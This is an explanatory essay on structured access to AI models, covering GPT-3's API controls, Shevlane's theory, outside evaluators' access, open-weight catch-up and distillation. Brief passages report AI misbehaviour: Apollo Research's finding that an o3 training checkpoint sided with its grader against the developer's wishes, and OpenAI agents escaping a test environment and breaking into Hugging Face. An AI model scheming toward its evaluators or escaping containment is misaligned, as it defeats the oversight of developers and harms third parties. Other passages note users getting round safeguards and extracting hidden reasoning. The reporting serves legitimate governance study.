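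| 25 October 2022 | The wait for approval before launch | A move to an "outcomes-based approach" | Registration, with the possibility of review after launch |
| 9 November 2022 | Registration | Better prevention of misuse and less friction for developers | Automated and manual monitoring |

With the waiting list gone, developers could start experimenting immediately, but they still had to pass production review before going live. OpenAI's announcement (2021) barred customers from knowingly generating nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political persuasion, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI banned adult content after months of internal debate about AI Dungeon, explaining that its system could not yet reliably tell harmful adult material from acceptable material.

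Steven Adler, who led product safety at the time, later gave a fuller explanation in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that erotica itself was not the problem, but that the team worried about users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots, especially among people with mental illness, and lacked the tools to manage them.

The content filter that OpenAI had been offering since early 2021 sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI had deliberately set it to be cautious, which led to more false alarms. In August 2022 the company improved its automated checks by introducing the Moderation endpoint, a free service that developers' software could use to check text for sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, described the endpoint as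 faster and more accurate, and said developers would no longer need to build their own classifiers. Its designers reported that it handled typos and deliberate misspellings poorly, and that they had not rigorously tested it in languages other than English.

Two months later, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. According to the registration form from this period, they could launch as soon as they submitted it, provided they followed the rules and sent OpenAI an ID for each end user. Those IDs would let OpenAI trace abuse to one person without cutting off a whole application.

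Developers in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* had mixed feelings about the new freedom. One recalled long delays under the old system. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that it broke a rule. Production review at least gave honest developers an answer before they fully committed to a product.

On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and told them that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse". A developer quoted the notice in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* and asked whether the rules now allowed applications in which users supplied their own API keys. The first person to reply said that nobody had a definite answer.

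### Better understanding, or too many customers?

OpenAI may have made these changes because it had learned enough about the risks to use lighter, better-targeted controls, or because it could not keep reviewing each customer as the business grew.

The misuse OpenAI had found supports the first explanation. A reviewer saw a written description and a short video, but the trouble in AI Dungeon came from what players typed over many months. A monitoring system found it after Latitude had been a customer for most of a year. Monitoring could also cover developers who never launched an application. Adler said in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI had no content policy in December 2020 and that its early filter was "really, really inaccurate". He attributed part of the later permissiveness to more precise tools. He co-wrote both the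 March 2022 review and the moderation paper, so he had a stake in the work he was describing, but he has also sharply criticised OpenAI's safety record.

The evidence for the second explanation is mostly numerical. When Adler joined, OpenAI's product team had about 30 people. About 300 applications were live by March 2021, which works out to fewer than two approvals per working day. A team that size could probably manage this, though OpenAI never said how many applications it refused. Once anyone in a supported country could sign up, the number of applications could grow much faster than the number of reviewers. OpenAI could have hired more reviewers, but customers would still have had to wait.

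OpenAI gave its clearest explanation in March 2023, in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. It listed the removal of pre-launch review among several changes made after six months of collecting customers' feedback, and said that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" it. So customers wanted less friction, and OpenAI believed its monitoring was now good enough to allow it. The same list included two privacy concessions: OpenAI would no longer train models on API data unless a customer agreed, and would by default keep the data for only 30 days.

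That belief is difficult to test because OpenAI published no figures on misuse before and after the change. The new tools also did not replace all of production review. The Moderation endpoint did not check for spam, political persuasion, deception or malware, although OpenAI had banned all four. OpenAI may have had other ways to detect them, but it no longer asked developers in advance who would use an application and how they would prevent abuse.

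Adler also described competitive pressure, which neither explanation includes. A rival's decision to allow some use without a particular safeguard was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI's product team would allow it too. Each company could argue that its decision added little harm because the service was already available elsewhere, and standards could fall as every company made the same argument.

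OpenAI probably relaxed the controls because of growth and competition, and better tools made the change defensible. The company had good evidence that length limits did little and that monitoring caught things reviewers missed, but much less evidence that it could do without asking developers about their plans. Three weeks after dropping registration, it launched ChatGPT, which let the public type almost any request. Its reviewers had been most suspicious of this sort of open-ended product. OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for some customers. From 20 November 2026, companies need its permission before giving third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications built on them.

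## The case for structured access and the objections to it

OpenAI developed its controls on GPT-3 while running the service and changed many of them within two and a half years. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used these controls as an early example in a general theory of how to release powerful AI models. He argued that developers should let people use a model without direct access to it and prevent them from altering or rebuilding it.

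### Two kinds of control

AI researchers who worried about misuse had mostly asked which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, because a model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. Holding back some of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, feared that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could generate any of its replies, including offensive ones.

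Shevlane didn't count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

His alternative was to share the tool but withhold the information. Some biology laboratories already work this way when they print DNA to order. Customers get the DNA they need, and the laboratory can screen each order for material that could go into a biological weapon.

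A developer who wants to do the same with a model needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and what the model will do. The developer can build some of them into the model and others into the procedure for getting access. For example, a company that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses could try to remove medical content from the training data, and could also vet its customers and turn away those who want diagnoses.

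Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by changing the model or building their own version. Shevlane's argument depends on this second kind of control, because safety work on a model is worth much less once other people can undo it. If a developer trains a model to lack some dangerous ability and then publishes the weights, data and code, someone else can train the ability back in or repeat the original training with different data. Vetting users doesn't help either if one of them can give a copy to someone the developer refused.

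Shevlane then compared software that runs on the user's computer with a service that runs on the developer's. Engineers have proposed controlling distributed software by encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or by making the model so sensitive that small changes ruin it. He called controlling such software "an uphill struggle", because the developer can't see what users do and a determined user may recover the model. He accepted this approach mainly where a remote service is impractical, as in self-driving cars, which may not always have an internet connection.

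With a cloud service, users have no copy to alter. The developer can also enforce rules that would be hard to build into software, such as allowing the same text for one customer's purpose but not another's, and can change those rules later. Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects become clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer who still controls access can at least withdraw the model.

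### What Shevlane took from GPT-3

GPT-3 showed that a company could run a structured access system commercially, and that applications could limit what people did with the model. To build a chatbot that discussed only mathematics, a developer could put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to answer a question about American politics. GPT-3 might then follow the pattern.

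Outsiders also did useful research on GPT-3 without the weights, using only the API to measure its biases and how truthful its answers were. OpenAI later let users fine-tune the model and obtain embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text.

Shevlane wanted developers to go further, especially for safety research. Researchers could submit code that examined a model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Developers could also provide checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders could study how its behaviour developed. Trusted researchers might get special logins with deeper access than paying customers had. He left open how much of a model's workings a developer could expose before someone could use the information to rebuild it.

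### When the argument holds

Structured access requires the weights to stay secure. A single theft or leak permanently turns a hosted model into an open one, so Shevlane called for strong defences against intruders. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation (training another model on its outputs), so he suggested limiting how many requests each user could make. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the three firms were sharing information to detect distillation that broke their terms of service.

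The developer must also be able to recognise harmful use. OpenAI was slow to do so with AI Dungeon, and some harmful requests look the same as legitimate ones. A question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from the engineer trying to fix it. Even when a developer knows what it wants to block, users can sometimes get round the safeguards on a served model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

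A third condition is that nobody can freely download an equivalent model. Refusing a customer achieves little if they can get similar help elsewhere, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months.

Finally, the developer has to be willing to enforce its rules. Structured access lets a company refuse customers but doesn't require it to, and each refusal costs money. Competition can weaken this willingness, as Steven Adler described at OpenAI. A company can choose to spend more on security and enforcement, but it can't stop a competitor from publishing comparable weights.

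### How much access researchers need

Critics of API access object that researchers who see only a model's answers can't study it properly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations and some ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internals.

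Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on how well they choose those inputs. They may conclude that a model can't do something when it has merely learned to refuse. Fine-tuning the model can reveal the ability, and examining its internals can expose behaviour that testers would miss by prompting alone.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results depended on the task:

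| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detect that a developer had substituted the answer to a different input | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger auditor |

So an API can be enough to check for some kinds of unfairness, but it can be a poor way to check on a developer that might cheat. The networks were simple stand-ins for human auditors, who might do better with the same access. The lie-detection experiment used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose weights can be downloaded, because the researchers needed to see every layer.

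Shevlane responded to this objection by proposing deeper access without handing over the weights, and Charnock and colleagues agree that an API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators also need privacy from the company, because it is hard to trust their independence or results without it. For example, testing a model through its owner's API reveals the test questions to the company, which could then train the model to answer them.

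A trial in August 2026 addressed both sides' concerns. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The setup kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. According to the report on the method, the extra computing cost was below 5%, and most of the expense lay in legal agreements and code review.

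The trial was much more limited than the remote research Shevlane had in mind. AVERI graded the model's answers and didn't examine its internals. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, while the strongest models need many.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has taken up the idea of opening checkpoints. It argued in a July 2026 essay, summarised by MINT Research, that a model might begin scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer doesn't want) partway through training, then show no sign of it by the end. Apollo had studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with whatever would grade it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of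 the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. One scenario is weak evidence about models in general, but nobody could have found this change by testing only the final version.

In practice, researchers get whatever access a company chooses to give, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, says is often limited to an API. Charnock and colleagues also found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

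Outsiders got only restricted access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices in the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training.

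Companies have since offered much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers would have company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic couldn't veto their reports, but could require them to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand.

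Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers had to trust METR's judgement on evidence they couldn't see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) noted that what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

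There is also a dispute over who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a coalition of evaluators, including METR, had written a letter demanding the same access as internal assessors, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The blogger SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that it was not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, and partly because METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't submitted its latest model to a British government institute for testing, which showed that it could decline a review altogether.

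The critics are right that an ordinary API is inadequate for much safety research, and Shevlane made the same point in 2022. Developers have since shown that they can let outsiders see far more without publishing the weights. The harder problem is that outsiders mostly have no right to this access and depend on the goodwill of the company they are examining.

### Who decides what people may do with a model

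Structured access also lets a private company decide who may use a general-purpose technology. For instance, OpenAI applied rules it had written itself when it refused to keep serving Jason Rohrer's chatbot site.

Shevlane replied that the developer doesn't have to make these decisions. Governments could set rules for access and require companies to apply them, much as they require shops not to sell alcohol to children. A neutral third party could decide which applications to permit. He also proposed a shared platform that would host models from many developers, including university laboratories that couldn't afford to run a secure service. The platform would employ experts to set consistent terms of access.

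Companies have moved some way towards outside oversight, but they still choose their customers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Such a body could tell the public whether a model was safe to offer, but a developer like Rohrer would still need somewhere to challenge a refusal of access.

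Government rules would also create a problem for people outside the countries that make them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that most closed models come from American companies or from Chinese ones under government supervision, which leaves Europe and poorer countries with little say. It mentions an international committee, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, as one possible remedy, but says present rivalries favour an arms race. Governments may also want to restrict access more than the developer does, as when the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its security model Mythos to more companies.

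### Power and revenue

A related complaint is that hosted models concentrate power in the firms that own them. Shevlane doubted that publishing the weights would spread that power, because a person who downloads a model can use it freely but gains no power over how others use it. He distinguished two meanings of "democratising" AI: letting many people use the technology, and letting them decide together how it should be used. Open release lets more people use a model but can undermine collective decisions about its use, because those decisions cannot bind people who already have copies.

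He added that wider availability can help those who are already powerful. Making handcuffs easier to buy mostly helps the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using surveillance software on the boss.

The distinction between freedom and power is sound, but an API customer also has no say over how other people use the model, and has less freedom than someone with a copy. The handcuffs comparison works for surveillance tools but less well for a language model, which a student or a small clinic can use as readily as a ministry can. Shevlane also says little about money in this reply, though a company can spend the income from a hosted model on training the next one, which makes it harder for others to catch up.

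The commercial advantage has made critics suspicious of warnings about open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. He is right about this regardless of what Anthropic stands to gain, but the company's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules.

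Publishing weights wouldn't remove the largest firms' other advantages. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can have open weights while a few organisations still control the data and computing power behind it. Open release mainly takes away the developer's control over who uses the model and at what price. This is a real limit on a company's power, even if it does little to help others train a leading model.

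### Scrutiny and competition from open models

Supporters of open models also argue that openness is good for safety because many people can examine the models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research". OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that open weights help academics study the internals of AI models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other benefits, including reproducible experiments, model versions for neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers.

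Closed development can also hide failures. Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies involved disclosed them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered or confirmed them. Open weights wouldn't fully solve this, because a company can conceal what happens during training and internal use even if it later publishes the model.

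*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on open-weight models may make their use harder to see without reducing the risk in proportion. It cites the release of DeepSeek R1 despite American limits on the hardware its developer could buy. The argument is strong when an equivalent model is already in circulation, but weaker when a model is well ahead of the others, because keeping its weights private may deny dangerous abilities to people who have no substitute.

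*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 study that found little evidence that open weights had increased the most commonly discussed kinds of misuse beyond what existing tools allowed. The study covered much weaker models than those of 2026, so it is weak evidence that publishing the weights of today's strongest models would be safe.

Several recent proposals would therefore set different release rules for different models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep open weights for less capable systems and withhold them for the most powerful. *Beyond the Binary* would allow release under suitable conditions and restrict it where there is a credible threat of misuse. Researchers and small companies would keep many of the benefits of open models, but what they learned from weaker systems might not apply to the strongest.

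Such a policy also requires someone to judge a model before its release, while a mistake can still be reversed. In 2024, OpenAI recommended that developers planning to publish a model's weights first test how a malicious user could modify it, including by fine-tuning. Testing only the model's intended uses would miss abilities that others could add.

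## How long withheld weights keep a capability scarce

Structured access loses most of its value once anyone can download an equivalent model. Ben Cottier studied how soon models comparable to GPT-3 appeared in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which covers developments up to November 2022. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Outside researchers couldn't obtain the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, and even then they needed approval.

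### Nine models compared

Cottier used "diffusion" to mean the spread of models, code, data and know-how from one developer to others. He examined nine language models, including GPT-3, and classed seven of them as "GPT-3-like". To qualify, a model had to be trained to predict text, use all its parameters for every prediction, and have taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times that many.

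Cottier's study distinguished several ways for a capability to spread. A developer can publish its model, or another team can replicate it, which means training the same design from scratch and scoring within 2% of the original on the same tests. A team can also reach similar results by making small changes to a known method, or discover the same thing independently. Cottier left out theft and leaks by staff, which didn't seem to have played a part up to then. He worked from published papers and correspondence with researchers. Most of his figures are best guesses, each with a range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

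DeepMind finished training its model Gopher in December 2020 but didn't announce it for another year, so OpenAI had lost its lead long before the public could have known.

Meta made the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that largely followed GPT-3's published design. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for access to the largest, OPT-175B. Meta's team argued that API-only access was slowing research on problems such as bias and toxic output.

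OPT-175B was a good but imperfect copy of GPT-3. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, but fell somewhat behind on average when the prompt included them. It also showed more stereotyped bias in almost every category tested. Zhang and colleagues ran some of these comparisons by querying GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so API access also helped a competitor evaluate its copy.

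People without research credentials waited longer. In July 2022 BigScience, an international collaboration led by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model similar in size to GPT-3 that anyone could download. But in mid-November, almost 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had posted weights for a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

### What it cost to catch up

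Meta spent far less on its copy than OpenAI had spent on the original. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
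| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Going by the best guesses, the cost of the final training run fell by a factor of seven in two years, though the true factor could be anywhere from 2 to 22.

Better chips account for much of the fall. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Free software had also improved. Meta built on Megatron-LM, a set of tools Nvidia had published for splitting the training of one model across many chips.

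According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the BigScience model, training OPT-175B used 324 megawatt-hours of electricity, about a quarter of the 1,287 used to train GPT-3. Meta's team announced that developing OPT-175B had produced only a seventh of GPT-3's carbon emissions, but that figure overstates the gain in efficiency because the rest of the difference came from cleaner electricity.

Two months before Meta released OPT-175B, DeepMind published a way to train models with even less computation. It found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of text, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Cottier used DeepMind's formula to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion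 training tokens should predict text as well as GPT-3 after about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. He estimated that such a run would cost around $1 million on rented chips. The finding came too late to help Meta, but developers who started later could use it.

Computing power was the main obstacle to developing a GPT-3-like model. Cottier estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Collecting the raw text cost perhaps $660,000, and researchers had already published most of the necessary ideas. Cottier was 85% confident that in the first two years only companies with more than $10 million and a serious interest in machine learning had built such a model, alone or with universities or governments.

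Expertise was the next barrier, though money could partly make up for a lack of it. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven laboratories had the skills and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a computing budget of about $2 million. A team with $10 million would have room for more mistakes, and might need only about four people with two years' relevant experience between them. Teams needed that experience to keep the training running. Meta reported that over two months, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. They also had to step in repeatedly when the training became unstable.

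Running a trained model costs far less than training it. Cottier estimated that someone with a copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 for the same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The user would need a good programmer, but not a large company's budget. So the cost of training keeps a capability scarce only until one developer pays it and publishes the weights.

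### EleutherAI and the missing code

EleutherAI, an independent group whose researchers mostly worked part-time, also tried to replicate GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had decided in 2019 not to publish a copy of GPT-2. The group wanted academics and independent researchers to have large models to study, which it thought would make research in the field more responsible. It also wanted to speed up safety research on the largest models.

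EleutherAI spent almost no money of its own. CoreWeave, a young cloud computing company, lent the group chips for free, partly to test its own hardware. Two people did most of the work, and in February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was clearly weaker than GPT-3. French state research agencies gave BLOOM's developers about €3 million of computing. Cottier ranked such sponsorship second among the things that helped GPT-3's imitators, ahead of free training software.

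OpenAI hadn't published the code it used to train GPT-3. Cottier estimated that having it would have saved EleutherAI about two months (one to six) and Meta about two weeks (one to six). EleutherAI had fewer experienced engineers and had to spend much more time working out how to do what OpenAI had already done. The GPT-3 paper did give OpenAI's training settings, such as how quickly to adjust the weights. EleutherAI didn't have the resources to search for better settings, so it based its own on OpenAI's, and using them may have saved it two weeks.

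These are rough guesses, but it makes sense that withholding code would slow the weakest imitators most. That is useful if the worry is amateurs copying a dangerous model. It does much less to slow a large rival, and it also delays independent researchers like EleutherAI's, who wanted a model so they could study its risks.

### Keeping the weights but spreading the idea

OpenAI's API kept GPT-3's weights private, but anyone could read the GPT-3 paper and see what the model did. Its most important finding was that a model could become much more capable simply by being larger and training on more text. Shevlane recorded that some researchers concerned about risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the model, because it encouraged others to build the same thing.

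Cottier concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up its imitators. Excitement grew sharply some weeks after the paper came out, when people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. OpenAI's reviewers could stop an application from producing spam, but harmless and impressive applications still publicized the underlying idea.

Google had the chips, engineers and data to build a GPT-3-like model, but didn't publish a clearly better one, PaLM, until April 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google had the resources even before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether such a model would have been a priority. DeepMind researchers had begun building larger models before GPT-3 appeared, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

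Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought both companies' work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He couldn't separate the effects of the paper, the demonstrations and rumours between laboratories. His evidence comes largely from a few conversations, so his conclusion that the work came sooner is more reliable than his estimate of how much sooner.

Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays probably slowed imitation significantly. OpenAI could have kept its method and results secret for longer, but by June 2020 it wanted customers, and it couldn't sell the capability while keeping it secret.

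### The gap in 2026

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months instead of years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without anyone publishing a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

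The gap doesn't shrink steadily. Raschka put Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 at 130 days in January 2025. *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

For computer hacking, most estimates are longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

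The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind the frontier on short tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill. On longer simulated attacks it was almost seven months behind. One of these attacks had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It treated the long simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models.

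These estimates and Cottier's 23 months start and stop the clock at different events.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, replica of GPT-3 | OpenAI publishes its paper | Meta offers approved researchers an equally good model | 23 months |
| Raschka, overall ability | A closed model with the same score becomes available | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
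| AISI, hacking | A company releases a closed model with similar results | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | Leading closed models reach the same score | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Cottier measured the time until Meta produced a deliberate copy of GPT-3, built to nearly the same design. The newer estimates measure the time until any open-weight model, whatever its design, reached the same score, which is an easier standard to meet. But Cottier counted only up to the date when researchers could apply for the weights, while the newer estimates use models that anyone can download. If he had counted up to BLOOM's release instead, and if BLOOM was as good as GPT-3, his figure would have been about 25 months. The gap has therefore narrowed a great deal, even allowing for the different methods.

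All these methods measure the gap from when the public learned of a model or could use it. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The time between a capability's first appearance in a laboratory and its free release can therefore be several months longer than the published gap.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on questions available online, which would make open models look closer than they are.

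Open models may not be further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about level overall with a closed model from December 2025, but level in hacking with one from February 2026. A reasonable estimate of the gap is two to ten months, depending on the ability and the test.

A model can be months out of date and still be dangerous. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox users from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to those users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Older models also get easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that people could match the best models' performance on ordinary consumer hardware within a year.

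AISI described the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Even a few months are therefore worth having if defenders use them. The delayed release of GPT-4 raises the separate question of whether a similar argument justifies months of testing before launch.

Some developers of open-weight models have also begun to delay or limit their releases. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through an API, with the weights to follow in about 12 days. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software. This reduction could keep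 the gap in hacking ability wider than the gap in general ability until someone reverses it.

### Distillation

Even when a company keeps its weights private, a competitor can train a model on the answers that the company's model gives. Companies commonly and legitimately use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but the leading American firms' terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

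Distillation can shorten the last stages of training, because the competitor can train on the stronger model's answers to hard problems instead of working out for itself what good answers look like. It doesn't transfer the stronger model's weights, design or training text, and the competitor still needs a capable model to start with and enough chips to train it further. The new model also learns mainly about the subjects the competitor asked about, so a few million answers about programming will not transfer all of the stronger model's other knowledge.

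The most valuable material for distillation is often text that users aren't meant to see. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on the exact reasoning for programming and defensive security tasks did better than models trained on summaries.

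In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

The most detailed public case from OpenAI came in September 2026, when its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an organised attempt, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The people behind it manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered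 no hard evidence for this.

The accused companies deny that they owe their progress to copying. DeepSeek wrote in the journal Nature in September 2025 that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from them indirectly. Moonshot had earlier attributed the improvement in its previous model, Kimi K3, to original design changes, according to the commentator She Zongming (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng.

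She Zongming added that Moonshot had improved its model again with Kimi K3.1 Pro even after American firms strengthened their defences. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Chinese developers depend entirely on distillation, but it doesn't show that they never use it. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more training at the end, when distilled answers are most useful, and it could have collected material before OpenAI shut the campaign down. The campaign explains K3 itself much less well, because Moonshot was already planning to publish K3's weights by the end of July.

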